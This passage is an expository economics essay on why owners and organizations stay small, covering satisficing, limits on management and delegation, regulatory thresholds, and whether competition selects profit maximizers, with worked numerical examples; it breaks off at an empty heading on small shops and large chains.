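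A seller who accepts $16,000 only because they lack information would still gladly take $25,000. A business owner might stop expanding for the same reason. Satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough, is therefore weak evidence of contentment, and better information could lead such an owner to expand.

Simon also thought that people's aspiration level tends to rise when they easily find satisfactory options and to fall when they struggle to find them. Failure can also lead people to search more widely. The more persistent they are, the more they widen the search instead of lowering their aspiration level.

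Richard Cyert and James March applied these ideas to companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Managers who reach their target tend to leave things as they are, while those who miss it look for a remedy, usually close to where the problem appeared. Sinha, Bromiley and Joseph, in *Aspiration Adaptation*, give Cyert and March's formula for how the target changes:

Aₜ = a₁Aₜ₋₁ + a₂Pₜ₋₁ + a₃Cₜ₋₁.

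A is the firm's aspiration level, or target, P is its own result and C is the result of comparable firms. The weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ add up to 1, so the new target is an average of last year's target, last year's result and comparable firms' result. An average cannot be higher than the highest number in it. If a firm has met its target and is doing at least as well as its rivals, that highest number is its own latest result, so success can raise its target towards that result but never above it.

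One possible explanation for steady growth is that firms keep raising their targets. The management scholar Philip Bromiley suggested in 1991 that firms doing at least as well as their industry aim slightly above their last result, and he set the target at 1.05 times that result. Firms can also keep raising their targets because they compare themselves with a growing rival.

Suppose four owners each start with a yearly profit of $100,000 and can always expand just enough to reach their target. One has a fixed target, and one always wants 5 percent more than last year. The other two use Cyert and March's formula, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and compare themselves with a rival who starts at $150,000.

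| Owner's yearly profit, in thousands | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Formula, rival stays the same | 110 | 134 | 145 | 150 |
| Formula, rival grows 5% a year | 110 | 147 | 193 | 519 |
| Wants 5% more than last year | 105 | 128 | 163 | 432 |

All four owners are satisficers, and each always has a target that a finite profit would meet. Yet two of them grow without limit. The owner who follows a growing rival ends up with the largest business of the four, despite never aiming to catch up with the rival. How much is enough for this owner depends almost entirely on whom they compare themselves with.

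Luck can push the target up too. After an exceptionally good year, an owner will expect more of the next one, and a return to normal profit will look like failure. A persistent owner might then expand to get back to the higher figure, while another would let the target gradually fall again.

An owner's target could stay fixed if it is tied to something outside the business, such as the cost of supporting a family, or if the owner compares the business only with others that are not growing. An owner might also have more than one target. Simon allowed for choices in which an option must be good enough in several respects at once, such as salary, climate and the pleasantness of the work. An owner who wants at least $130,000 a year and at most 45 hours of work a week could come to want $200,000 and still not expand, because a bigger firm would take too many hours.

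Sinha and colleagues tested four models of how targets are set on teams of MBA students, who set sales targets for simulated battery companies for up to eight rounds. Bromiley's rule, which produces steady growth by itself, fitted worst. Models that let teams respond differently to results above and below their target did better than Cyert and March's original formula. *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization* found that a real company's past targets and past results both shaped its current targets. According to Sinha and colleagues, past targets had the largest influence in that study, which would make targets slow to change.

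Other studies disagree about how much comparison with rivals matters, although Luo and Shinkle (2024) still treat it as one of the three basic influences on a firm's targets. Students and bank managers are also a poor guide to how plumbers behave, because their job is to set a target for the next period and try to meet it, while a plumber with enough work may go years without setting one.

### How to separate preference from prospects

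A convincing study would offer owners growth that was certain to be profitable and see who turned it down. Researchers would first ask a large group of owners, before their businesses opened, what size, income and working hours they wanted, and how much extra money they would need to run a business twice as large. Later, the researchers would offer some of them, chosen at random, a long contract with a guaranteed profit and the money to expand. They would randomly vary the size of the profit and whether the offer included a trained manager to run the new part of the business.

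An owner who refused an extra $50,000 a year, with no extra work, would be a very clear case of restraint by choice. One who accepted only if the offer included a manager probably wanted the money but not the work of running a larger firm, or doubted that they could do it. An owner who had said they wanted a small business but accepted every profitable offer had most likely meant that their prospects for growth were poor. If owners' earlier answers predicted who refused, we could trust surveys like the one from 2006 much more.

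This would be expensive, but there are cheaper substitutes. At the Brookings meeting, Ricardo Reis pointed out that subsidies for small businesses have varied greatly between places and over time, and asked whether economists could use that variation to measure the subsidies' effects. But most of these subsidies reward firms for being small, so the useful cases would be those that paid firms to expand.

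After the offers, the researchers would also have to keep asking owners what they wanted. Antoinette Schoar, who studies entrepreneurial finance, sent comments to the Brookings meeting about her work with small businesses in developing countries. She and her colleagues had found that management training and consulting could change what owners expected and wanted, as well as how much they produced. At least some of these owners seem to have had no interest in growth because they faced obstacles they thought they could not overcome.

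## The view that internal limits, not modest aims, keep organizations small

Economists who stress internal limits think many owners who seem contented are like the ones Schoar worked with. On this view, an owner finds each new activity harder to direct than the last and stops expanding when the added difficulty outweighs the added earnings.

### Why one firm does not do everything

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist when people could buy everything they need from one another. He answered that buying has costs. A restaurant that buys its bread has to find a baker, compare prices and agree on terms. If it employs a baker instead, one contract replaces many, and the baker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. For Coase, a firm grows when it starts directing an activity that it could have bought on the market.

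This raises the question of why one big firm does not carry out all production. Coase suggested that each extra activity may cost more to organize than the last, and that an entrepreneur with more to direct may use people and materials less well. A large firm may also have to pay more for what it needs, because small firms have attractions besides money. The firm stops expanding when organizing one more activity would cost as much as buying it on the market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organize.

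Suppose a restaurant saves $10,000 a year on each activity it takes over from a supplier. Managing a baker costs the owner $4,000 in time and mistakes, adding a laundry costs another $8,000, and adding a vegetable farm another $12,000. The owner will take on the baker and the laundry but not the farm, however much they want to be rich. Coase expected these costs to rise faster when the activities are far apart, differ from one another, or involve prices that change often.

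The extra pay that large firms have to offer can reflect personal taste. If capable people like being their own boss, a growing firm has to pay them more to run one of its departments. A firm might therefore stay small because other people prefer to work for themselves, even if its owner wants it to grow.

Coase did not explain in detail why directing more activity gets harder. Canback's *Limits of Firm Size* quotes Frank Knight's complaint that economists often mentioned "diminishing returns to management" but rarely discussed them scientifically.

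### Instructions that change on the way down

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, offered an explanation based on how messages change as people pass them on. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people repeat a text or copy a drawing in a chain. In one chain, a drawing of an owl became a recognizable cat after eighteen copies. Bartlett's subjects were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

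In a large firm, the person at the top learns about the shop floor through a chain of managers and sends instructions back down it. Williamson assumed that each subordinate carries out only a fraction *a* of what a superior intends, so after k levels, only aᵏ of the original intention is carried out.

Suppose each manager directs ten people. A worker who did exactly what the head of the firm wanted would produce $80,000 worth of goods a year, and each worker costs $50,000, including a share of the managers' pay.

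| Production workers | Levels crossed | Yearly profit if 90% survives each level | Yearly profit if 80% survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | $220,000 | $140,000 |
| 100 | 2 | $1.5 million | $120,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | $8.3 million | −$9 million |
| 10,000 | 4 | $24.9 million | −$172 million |
| 100,000 | 5 | −$276 million | −$2.4 billion |

The most profitable of these sizes is 10,000 workers if 90 percent survives each level, and only ten if 80 percent does. If 95 percent survived, the most profitable firm would have a billion workers, so control loss would not limit any real firm. The theory can therefore explain almost any size, depending on a fraction that is very hard to measure.

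Williamson thought that control would weaken even if every subordinate wanted exactly what the boss wanted. Misunderstandings would still accumulate, and a boss can absorb only so much information, so taking on a new division means knowing less about the old ones. Subordinates with their own aims make the loss of control worse, but his theory does not depend on them, unlike the view that firms stay small because owners fear dishonest managers.

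Calvo and Wellisz objected in 1978 that the result depends on how superiors supervise. If employees cannot tell when someone is checking their work, they have reason to work properly all the time, and adding levels does not limit the firm's size. The limit can return if employees know when they are being checked. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, reply that this argument needs bold extra assumptions and that later work refuted it mathematically. Bartlett's subjects were also not being lazy, and Calvo and Wellisz's argument seems to address laziness more than misunderstanding.

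van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further and argue that monitoring can never make a copied message more faithful than the original. That is true, but head offices don't have to rely on a single chain of copies. They can repeat an instruction, send auditors to a factory or count the finished goods, and each of these can catch errors that the chain introduced. Firms with hundreds of thousands of employees do exist, so control loss must be low enough in some kinds of work for such firms to pay.

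Williamson later raised a harder problem himself in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). A large firm could buy several small ones, let each carry on as before, and interfere only when that would raise profit. It should then do at least as well as the separate firms. Williamson answered that the head office cannot credibly promise to interfere only when it helps, and that managers who no longer own a business have less reason to look after it.

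### One manager's talent, and the time it takes to train another

Robert Lucas left out the hierarchy in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms* (1978). He assumed that people differ in managerial talent and that everyone's span of control is limited, so even a talented manager gets less out of each extra worker as the firm grows.

In a simple version, a manager with talent x and n workers brings in 100x√n thousand dollars a year, and each worker costs $50,000. Profit is highest when n = x². Someone with a talent of 1 should employ one person and will earn $50,000, the same as an employee. A manager who is twice as good should employ four people, and one who is ten times as good should employ a hundred. People with a talent below 1 earn more working for somebody else.

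In Lucas's model, all managers want as much profit as possible, but many run tiny firms because their talent only just makes running one worthwhile. Lucas conceded that the model doesn't describe what managers do, except that some do it better than others. Since we can't observe talent directly, an economist who sees a firm with four employees can always conclude that its manager has the level of talent for which four employees is the most profitable number.

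Edith Penrose's limit, which also slows the firms in Marris's model, restricts how fast a firm can grow, not how large it can become. In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) she argued that a firm cannot hire a ready-made management team. Newcomers have to learn how the firm works and how to work with each other, and only people already there can teach them. Those people also have to plan the expansion. Once the newcomers know their jobs and the new operations become routine, the firm has more managers with experience and can expand again.

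Suppose ten experienced managers can plan a year's expansion and train one new colleague. A firm with twenty such managers can add two in the first year. If its management kept growing at 10 percent a year, it would have over 2,300 managers after fifty years. If it tried to double in a single year, half its managers would be beginners.

Penrose's limit might explain why no large firm has yet replaced a plumbing business that has had three employees for twenty years, since even a very ambitious firm can enter only so many markets at once. But it can't explain why the plumbing business itself hasn't grown.

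### What an outside manager is worth

An owner who has run out of time can hire someone else to manage part of the business. In *Lack of Selection and Limits to Delegation*, Akcigit, Alp and Peters (2021) built a model in which a firm's size depends on how well this delegation works.

The owner has a fixed amount of management time, T, and divides it equally among n product lines, each with yearly sales of Y. A line that gets T/n of the owner's time earns a profit of (T/n)^σ Y before the firm pays any outside managers. The number σ is between 0 and 1, so each extra hour on a line helps less than the one before. The firm's total profit is

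n × (T/n)^σ Y = T^σ n^(1−σ) Y.

If T is 0.25 and σ is 0.5, a firm with one line earns 0.5Y. With four lines, each gets a quarter of the owner's time and earns 0.25Y, so the firm earns Y in total. It sells four times as much, but its profit only doubles. Akcigit and colleagues estimate similar values for India, 0.27 for T and 0.47 for σ.

The owner can also hire outside managers. If m is the amount of management hired for a line, the line gets a total of T/n + αm, where α is the efficiency of delegation. This efficiency is low if the owner spends much of the day checking that managers aren't stealing or shirking, and it might rise if software made them easier to monitor.

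Suppose each line has sales of $1 million, and a manager with as much time as the owner costs $100,000 a year. The table shows the owner's profit after paying for the best number of managers.

| Product lines | No outside managers | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 4 | $1 million | $1 million | $1.25 million |
| 16 | $2 million | $2.5 million | $4.25 million |

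An owner with one line doesn't need managers, so better ones bring no gain. When α is 0.2, hiring starts to pay only beyond four lines, and each new line after that adds $125,000 rather than a shrinking amount. When α is 0.4, hiring pays from just beyond the first line, and each further line adds $250,000. The model sets no maximum size for such a firm. But the firm has to invest to win each new line from a rival, and it may lose the lines it already has, so firms in the model still differ in size.

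Better delegation also affects owners who have not hired anyone yet. An owner with two lines will invest more in winning a third if they expect to find a trustworthy manager once they have five.

### Seventeen textile firms

A field experiment in western India tested what happens when owners get help with management. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, gave randomly chosen textile plants free advice from a large consulting company. According to a 2010 draft of the study, the consultants approached 66 weaving firms with 100 to 1,000 employees, and 17 agreed to take part. The consultants spent a month diagnosing problems in every plant, including the controls, and then four more months helping the treatment plants put their recommendations into practice.

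Many of the factories had no system for recording defects, and kept yarn and spare parts in disorder. The consultants recommended 38 practices that were routine in richer countries, such as tracking defects, sorting stock and linking pay to performance. Before the experiment, the plants used about a quarter of these practices. Afterwards, the plants that received the full advice used 63 percent. Their productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year, and within three years the firms that owned them had opened more plants.

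So these owners were not content with their firms' size. But they had volunteered for five months of consulting and already employed about 270 people on average, so the sample probably included few contented owners. The new plants are also better evidence that the owners were ambitious than that they had been short of management time, because if a better-run plant earns more, even an owner with plenty of time has reason to build another. Bloom and colleagues concluded that firms had not adopted the practices earlier mainly because they lacked information.

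The evidence that management time limited these firms is mainly about the families that owned them. Every senior manager belonged to the owning family. Owners feared that an outsider would steal, for example by buying yarn from a friend at an inflated price and taking a share of the money, and Indian courts were too slow to be relied on to punish theft. The best predictor of a firm's size was the number of men in the family. The largest firms belonged to groups of brothers, while the best-managed firm had a single plant because its founder had no brothers or sons. In a policy brief, Bloom (2011) reports that one of the best managers gave "no sons, no brothers" as his reason for not expanding.

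But family can also affect ambition. A father with four sons may want four factories so each son can run one, while a man without heirs may see little point in building a second. The number of male relatives would then predict firm size even if owners could safely hire outsiders.

Akcigit and colleagues found a pattern among Indian manufacturers that helps to separate these explanations. Owners with larger households tend to have larger firms, but the link is weaker in states where more people say that most others can be trusted. Their estimates imply that a household 10 percent larger goes with a firm about 7 percent larger in a state where 10 percent of people say so, but only about 1.5 percent larger where half do. If large families mainly made owners more ambitious, it is unclear why trust would weaken the link so much. The estimate of trust's effect is imprecise, though, and large households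 may also provide cheap labour.

The textile experiment also provides some evidence about delegation. In the 2010 draft, owners of treated plants gave their plant managers more power over hiring, pay and investment, partly because better records made theft easier to notice. In the model's terms, advice about stock and defects had raised α.

The improvement only partly lasted. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that nine years after the experiment, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, though they still used many more than the control plants. Two of the most common explanations were that managers had left and that the directors lacked time. So even owners who know how to run a better factory can be too busy to do it.

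### How much delegation explains

In the data Akcigit and colleagues use, the average manufacturing establishment has 2.7 workers in India and 42.7 in the United States. Outside managers make up 1.65 percent of the workforce in India and 12.5 percent in the United States. These differences are consistent with the internal limits view, but causation could run the other way, because a firm with two workers doesn't need a hired manager.

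To separate the two, Akcigit and colleagues first set the model's other parameters to match each economy's firm sizes, entry and exit. They then estimated α from the remaining difference in the number of managers, using data on Indian migrants to account for differences in managers' skill. They used the textile experiment to estimate how much management matters for profit. They found that a given manager is about half as effective in an Indian firm as in an American one.

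They then changed α in each country and left everything else as it was.

| Change in the model | Average firm size | Employment share of small firms | Outside managers' share of workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| India gets American delegation | +3.6% | −3% | 1.65% → 3.9% |
| United States gets Indian delegation | −13.6% | +19% | 12.5% → 5.4% |

Indian firms would grow by less than 4 percent on average, which is tiny compared with the gap between 2.7 and 42.7 workers. Under other assumptions, the effect ranges from 0.6 to 6.5 percent. Indian firms would also still hire far fewer managers than American firms do, which suggests that Indian firms have few managers largely because they are small.

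The effects differ because good managers are useful only to firms that are otherwise able to grow. Akcigit and colleagues estimate that 89 percent of new Indian firms are "subsistence" firms, which never expand, compared with 40 percent in the United States. The Indian firms that can expand also find it much harder to do so than American ones, perhaps because of expensive credit, regulation or other obstacles. Removing one obstacle does little while the others remain. In the United States many firms are already growing, so worse delegation would hold back a large part of the economy.

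Poor delegation is therefore a weak explanation for why most Indian firms are small, but a much better one for why some well-run firms stop at one or two factories. It also affects income more than firm size. In the model, it accounts for 11 percent of the gap in income per person between the two countries.

Akcigit and colleagues assume that subsistence firms cannot expand, but their model doesn't explain why. They infer the number of these firms mainly from how often small firms close at different ages. The owners might lack skill, or they might be poor and have no better job available. They might also be content to stay small, and Akcigit and colleagues cite Hurst and Pugsley's survey as evidence that owners differ in this way. So the most detailed model of limits on delegation leaves most small Indian firms unexplained, and contented owners could account for some of them.

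### Stopping at 49 employees

Regulatory thresholds can also produce limits that look like choices. In France, many labour laws have applied only to firms with at least 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed that far more French firms had 49 employees than 50. Using a version of Lucas's model, they estimated that the laws cost firms the same amount as a 2.3 percent tax on labour would.

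A hypothetical French owner with 49 employees could earn $10,000 more a year from each extra worker, but would face $60,000 a year in new costs on reaching 50. Growth would raise profits only if the firm hired at least seven more people. If there were only enough work for three, the owner would refuse a cheap loan and turn customers away, just as an owner content with the firm's size would.

We can recognize this limit in a large group of firms because owners who were simply content with their size would have no particular reason to stop at 49 so often. But it is hard to recognize in a single firm, where even the owner may say that 49 feels about right. Like the American thresholds, this limit is too high to explain why the smallest firms stay small.

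### Why stagnant firms survive

In the model of Akcigit and colleagues, firms grow by taking products from each other. A firm that finds a better way to make a product replaces the firm that made it before, so a stagnant firm with one product survives only until another firm improves on that product. When capable owners cannot delegate, they have less reason to look for more products to make, and stagnant firms last longer. Akcigit and colleagues call this a lack of selection and quote Penrose's remark that small firms can survive because "bigger firms have not got around to mopping them up".

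Akcigit and colleagues estimate that an average product changes hands at a rate of about 5 percent a year in India and 12 percent in the United States. Even among Indian firms aged 21 to 25 years, 70 percent are subsistence firms, whereas virtually none of that age are in the American version of the model. India's larger share of subsistence firms at the start explains only part of this gap. When the researchers simulated American firms starting with India's mix of types, most of those still open after fifteen years were firms that could grow.

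The best-managed firm in the textile study is a small real example. It had one plant and no plans its founder could carry out alone, so it took few customers from its disorganized rivals. Akcigit and colleagues warn that programmes to help small firms, such as microfinance, could slow this kind of replacement further, though they may still be worthwhile as a way to help poor people.

An owner who is content with one product therefore benefits from the limits on other owners, whether or not their own firm is limited. But poor delegation accounts for only a small part of this protection. If Indian firms could delegate as effectively as American firms, the share able to grow would rise only from 34.4 to about 35.5 percent. Most stagnant firms would still face few expanding rivals, because few new firms can grow and growth would still be expensive for those that can.

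## Whether competition removes organizations that stop growing

Stagnant firms in India survive partly because few of their rivals expand. A contented owner has a harder time surviving in a market where many rivals do. The contented plumber, for example, gives up $45,000 a year, which a rival could use to win customers. Economists have argued since about 1950 over whether that extra money is enough to drive the smaller firm out of business.

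### Enough profit or the most profit

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that a firm survives if it makes a profit, even if a larger profit was possible. He compared competition to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everybody is loafing. The winners also don't need to know why they won. If thousands of travellers leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, and only one road has petrol stations, only the travellers on that road will keep going, and an observer might credit them with foresight.

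Alchian also warned against inferring much from an organization's long survival. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing through luck alone. So if a family firm has stayed small for a century, that shows staying small can work, but we can't tell whether it is a good strategy without knowing how many similar firms closed.

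Milton Friedman made the stronger claim in 1953 that a firm which behaves like a profit maximizer, for whatever reason, will "prosper and acquire resources with which to expand", while other firms lose resources and survive only if outsiders supply more. He concluded that economists could safely treat firms as profit maximizers.

The weak point in Friedman's argument is the claim that firms that don't maximize returns lose resources and survive only with outside help. The contented plumber isn't losing resources and needs no help. Friedman is right about this business only if something turns its smaller profit into a loss.

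*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) recounts Stephen Enke's 1951 suggestion that where firms compete actively, only those that come close to making the best possible decisions will earn enough to stay open. The usual reasoning is that successful firms expand and new ones enter, which pushes prices down until only the best-run firms cover their costs. Enke made an exception for isolated monopolies, which don't face this pressure.

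Edith Penrose was not persuaded and, according to HET Website's *The Maximization Debates*, asked what would produce the competition if not owners who want profit. Alchian replied that the market selects firms on the profit they make, whatever they intended. His reply answers her logically, but a trade made up entirely of contented owners would put little pressure on any of them. A small profit is dangerous only when some firms expand, whether from greed or by accident.

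### How a smaller profit becomes a loss

Sidney Winter tried to work out when Friedman's claim would hold. In the models he published from 1964 onwards, some with Richard Nelson, firms finance their growth from the profits they retain, so the firms that earn the most can grow the fastest.

Suppose two firms start with the same capital and put all their profit back into the business. One earns 10 percent a year and the other earns 8 percent. The less profitable firm's share of their combined capital falls from a half to 29 percent after fifty years, 14 percent after a hundred and under 3 percent after two hundred. But after the first fifty years its own capital is 47 times its starting amount, so a falling share doesn't mean that a firm is dying.

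The less efficient firm starts to fail only if both firms' growth lowers the price of what they sell. If the price falls until the more efficient firm just breaks even, the other will lose about 2 percent of its capital a year. Friedman's conclusion therefore holds only if the expanding firms grow so large, relative to the market, that their extra output leaves no profit for less efficient firms.

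In *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, Winter (1971) combined this kind of selection with Simon's idea of satisficing. The "innovating remnant" is the minority of firms that keep experimenting even when their methods pay well enough. Satisficers can last a long time if that minority is small or finds little.

How long organizations that stop growing last depends on the model. In the simplest version in Nelson and Winter's book, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology. Blume and Easley note in their survey that one way of operating is then the most profitable in all conditions, so the firms that use it come to dominate the market. Nelson and Winter thought real industries were more complicated. Collins explains in *Nelson and Winter's An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* that they showed inferior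 ways of operating can survive even after an industry has settled down. Firms may never discover the best way to operate. The best way can also change as the mix of firms changes, so one that did well against earlier rivals may do badly against the survivors.

In these results, satisficers survive because other firms don't know how to earn more, or because conditions change. An owner who knows how to earn more but chooses not to is in a different position, because rivals may also know how.

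### Why a profit maximizer eventually fails

The comparison between firms earning 10 and 8 percent left out bad luck, which can ruin a firm that is profitable on average. Dutta and Radner (1999) modeled this risk in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Friedman's. In their model, a profit maximizer is certain to fail eventually, while firms that pay their owners less may last forever.

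A firm in this model has reserves, and its earnings vary randomly from year to year with mean m and variance s. Its owner can pay out any part of the reserves at any time, and the firm fails when they reach zero. Profit here means the expected discounted sum of the firm's payouts, whereas Nelson and Winter used the word for a firm's earnings.

An extra dollar in reserve makes failure a little less likely, but it helps less the more the firm already has, while a dollar paid out today is always worth a dollar. So there is some level of reserves, b, above which a profit maximizer pays out everything. The reserves never rise above b, and each time they reach it there is some chance that a run of losses will take them to zero before they recover. If the firm keeps running that risk, it will eventually fail.

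If a firm starts with its reserves at the cap, its expected life is

(s/2m²)(e^(2mb/s) − 1) − b/m.

Suppose we measure money in units of the firm's average yearly earnings, so that m is 1, and suppose s is 4. The firm then makes a loss in about three years out of ten. It can expect to last about 9 years with a cap of 4, about 285 years with a cap of 10, and about 44,000 years with a cap of 20.

A profit maximizer, however, chooses the cap for profit rather than for a long life. The most profitable cap depends on the interest rate, and Dutta and Radner give a formula for it. For this firm, the formula gives the following.

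| Interest rate | Most profitable cap on reserves | Expected life |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 | 28 years |
| 5% | 8.4 | 120 years |
| 1% | 15.2 | 4,000 years |

So a profit maximizer with patient owners can fail in theory, but the risk is negligible in practice. If its owners instead discount the future at 10 percent, it will probably not last long after its founder dies.

If a profit-maximizing owner can also choose how risky the business is, they keep risk low when reserves are nearly gone. When reserves are close to the cap, they choose the highest average earnings available, even if that means more risk.

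### What it costs to last forever

Now suppose the firm pays out a fixed amount w each year, which is less than it earns on average. If it starts with reserves of y, its chance of never failing is

1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s).

A firm that pays out half its mean earnings and starts with reserves of 10 has a 92 percent chance of never failing. It can have the same staff, customers and average earnings in its thousandth year as in its first, but its reserves must keep growing over the long run. In an average year it adds half a year's earnings to them. If its trustees cap the reserves at any level, eventual failure becomes certain again.

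The same goes for the hospital whose trustees want forty beds and no more, provided they want it to exist forever. In this example, each extra year's earnings the hospital can hold in reserve multiplies its expected life by roughly 1.65. With reserves capped at 20 years' earnings, the chance of failing in any given century is about one in 440. Trustees who would accept those odds, rather than insist on permanence, can stop saving at a definite point.

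The 44,000 years shouldn't be taken literally. If the variance of earnings is 8 instead of 4, the same cap gives an expected life of about 570 years. The formula also assumes that average earnings never fall. A hospital in a town that people are leaving may lose money in most years, and then any fixed reserve will eventually run out.

A firm that holds back earnings still has to satisfy its investors. The table compares several policies for a firm that starts with reserves of 10 and faces an interest rate of 5 percent.

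| Policy | Chance of never failing | Present value of payouts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep at most 8.4 and pay out the rest | 0% | 21.6 |
| Pay out 0.9 a year | 39% | 15.2 |
| Pay out 0.8 a year | 63% | 14.2 |
| Pay out 0.5 a year | 92% | 9.6 |

Investors who supplied the initial 10 would get back more than they put in if the firm paid out 0.8 a year. If it paid out only 0.5, they would get back slightly less, so the firm would need an owner or donor willing to bear the loss.

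Dutta and Radner argue that investors insist only on the going rate of return. This answers an objection Friedman's defenders might raise, that nobody would invest in anything except the policy worth 21.6. Someone with an unusually good project can pay investors the going rate and still have money left over. A profit maximizer would take that surplus out, but an owner can also leave it in the firm. In one of their examples, the entrepreneur gives investors their market return, takes no pay, and lets the unpaid money build up as a reserve. The investors lose nothing because the entrepreneur pays for the firm's survival.

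In the model, new firms of both kinds then open every year. Profit maximizers keep failing and being replaced, so their number levels off, while the number of firms that never fail keeps growing. Eventually, almost all existing firms are ones that did not maximize profit.

But "long enough" can mean thousands of years. Suppose 99 profit maximizers open each year, each with an expected life of 120 years, along with one firm that pays out 0.8 and has a 63 percent chance of lasting forever. The number of maximizers settles at about 12,000, and the permanent firms take around 19,000 years to match that number. The result is a good argument against the claim that competition must leave only profit maximizers, but we can learn very little from it about the mix of firms in a real economy. It matters more where profit maximizers are impatient and keep small reserves.

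Takeovers are another danger, which the basic model leaves out. Dutta and Radner accept that a firm with large reserves may attract a buyer, and that this threat could limit how much it saves. Something like this may have happened to the lawsuit winners that kept their money and soon merged into other companies. A firm that saves in order to last forever is probably safest if nobody can buy it.

### When the best firm can be copied

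The surplus that pays for a firm's survival exists only because the best projects are scarce. Dutta and Radner say that when starting a firm involves some cost that nobody can recover, the market selects profit maximizers if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. An investor offered a thousand equally good firms has no reason to accept less than the most any of them can pay, so an owner who wants to hold some of that back cannot raise money.

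Even these profit maximizers eventually fail. Investors replace them with others like them, so selection works through who gets funded in the first place.

Instant copying is an extreme condition. If imitation takes any time, some early projects are still better than others, and the owners of the better ones have a surplus. The faster rivals can copy, the smaller that surplus is. A good restaurant is hard to copy because much of its quality depends on its particular chef and location, but successful software can be duplicated in seconds, which matters for selection among AI systems.

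### Markets where the maximizers win

In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) studied an economy where profit maximizers do take over. Each firm has one owner, who decides every year how much of its revenue to spend and how much to reinvest. Firms cannot borrow or sell shares. There is no bad luck, and a firm can double in size without raising its cost per unit.

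If two owners are equally patient and one firm consistently earns a higher return, the other firm's share of capital and its owner's consumption both fall towards zero. A firm that loses its share in this economy ends up with practically nothing, because workers supply the same amount of labour and other inputs every year and the growing firm buys more and more of them.

But the market selects for more than efficiency. The outcome depends on each firm's return multiplied by its owner's discount factor, which measures how much the owner values a dollar next year compared with one today. Suppose one firm turns each dollar into $1.10 and its owner has a discount factor of 0.95. A rival turns each dollar into $1.08, but its owner's discount factor is 0.98. In a simple case, the owners reinvest 95 and 98 percent of their revenue, so the more efficient firm grows by 4.5 percent a year and loses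 to its rival, which grows by 5.8 percent.

In this economy, competition puts owners who are content with what they have at a disadvantage. An owner might run every part of the business perfectly and still lose ground by taking the profit home instead of reinvesting it.

The two models give different results because they make different assumptions about growth and luck. In Blume and Easley's economy, a firm can expand indefinitely at the same cost and no run of bad years can ruin it, so reinvesting always helps it survive. Dutta and Radner assume that extra capital becomes less and less productive and that firms can go bankrupt. Coase and the economists who followed him gave good reasons to think that firms become harder to direct as they grow, and real firms go bankrupt. Blume and Easley's result is therefore a better guide to industries where expansion is cheap and predictable than to trades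 like plumbing.

Profit maximizers win out in Blume and Easley's model, but this does not make the economy efficient. As firms grow or shrink, prices change, and so does the ranking of which firms are most profitable. The economy can therefore cycle without ever settling. In their later survey, Blume and Easley add that inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones during this process.

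A stock market does not necessarily help either. If all investors judge firms correctly and can trade on every possible outcome, they never fund the wrong firms, so competition has nothing left to select. Blume and Easley show that if some investors are too optimistic and markets are incomplete, those investors may keep poor firms going indefinitely. The optimists don't necessarily lose their money, because their enthusiasm can raise asset prices so much that sensible investors save less and spend more now, which shrinks the sensible investors' wealth over time.

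### Surviving without keeping one's share

An organization can survive for centuries while its market share shrinks to almost nothing. Dutta and Radner describe a model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive come to make up nearly the whole population, while the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth. Whether caution wins in this model therefore depends on whether one counts firms or wealth.

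Small firms can remain common while large ones take more of the business. The United States has about as many very small firms as it did in 2007, but firms with fewer than 500 employees take a much smaller share of receipts than they did in the 1960s. These figures cover different sizes of firm and different periods, and small firms open and close all the time, so the figures don't show that any particular owner stayed in business.

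Whether losing share matters to an organization depends on what it wants. A plumber who wants to earn $130,000 a year can ignore a national chain a thousand times larger, as long as the plumber has enough customers. A newspaper that wants to influence elections can't ignore its rivals, because its influence depends on how many people read it instead of them. An organization whose goal concerns its position relative to others may have to grow whenever they do, like the owner who compared profits with a growing rival and never stopped expanding.

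A larger rival can also use its market share against smaller firms. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that a firm with market power may become more likely to survive than its competitors by giving up some of its own profit, if this reduces their chances of survival more than its own.

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of $100 minus $1 for each unit they sell in total, and each unit costs $10 to make. If each firm sells 30 units, the price is $40 and each earns $900 before overheads. Neither could earn more by changing only its own output. If one firm raises its output to 40, the price falls to $30, and its profit before overheads drops to $800 while its rival's drops to $600. If each has overheads of $700, the firm that expanded still makes $100, but its rival loses $100.

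This gives a firm that wants to outlast its rivals a reason to expand past the most profitable size, so it threatens profit maximizers as well as contented owners. But it depends on having few competitors. If one of two hundred local plumbers cuts prices, that plumber bears the whole cost and the others barely notice. Small firms in crowded trades are therefore unlikely to suffer from each other's spite. They have more to fear from a large firm that enters the trade and can affect the price by itself.

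### Small shops and large chains

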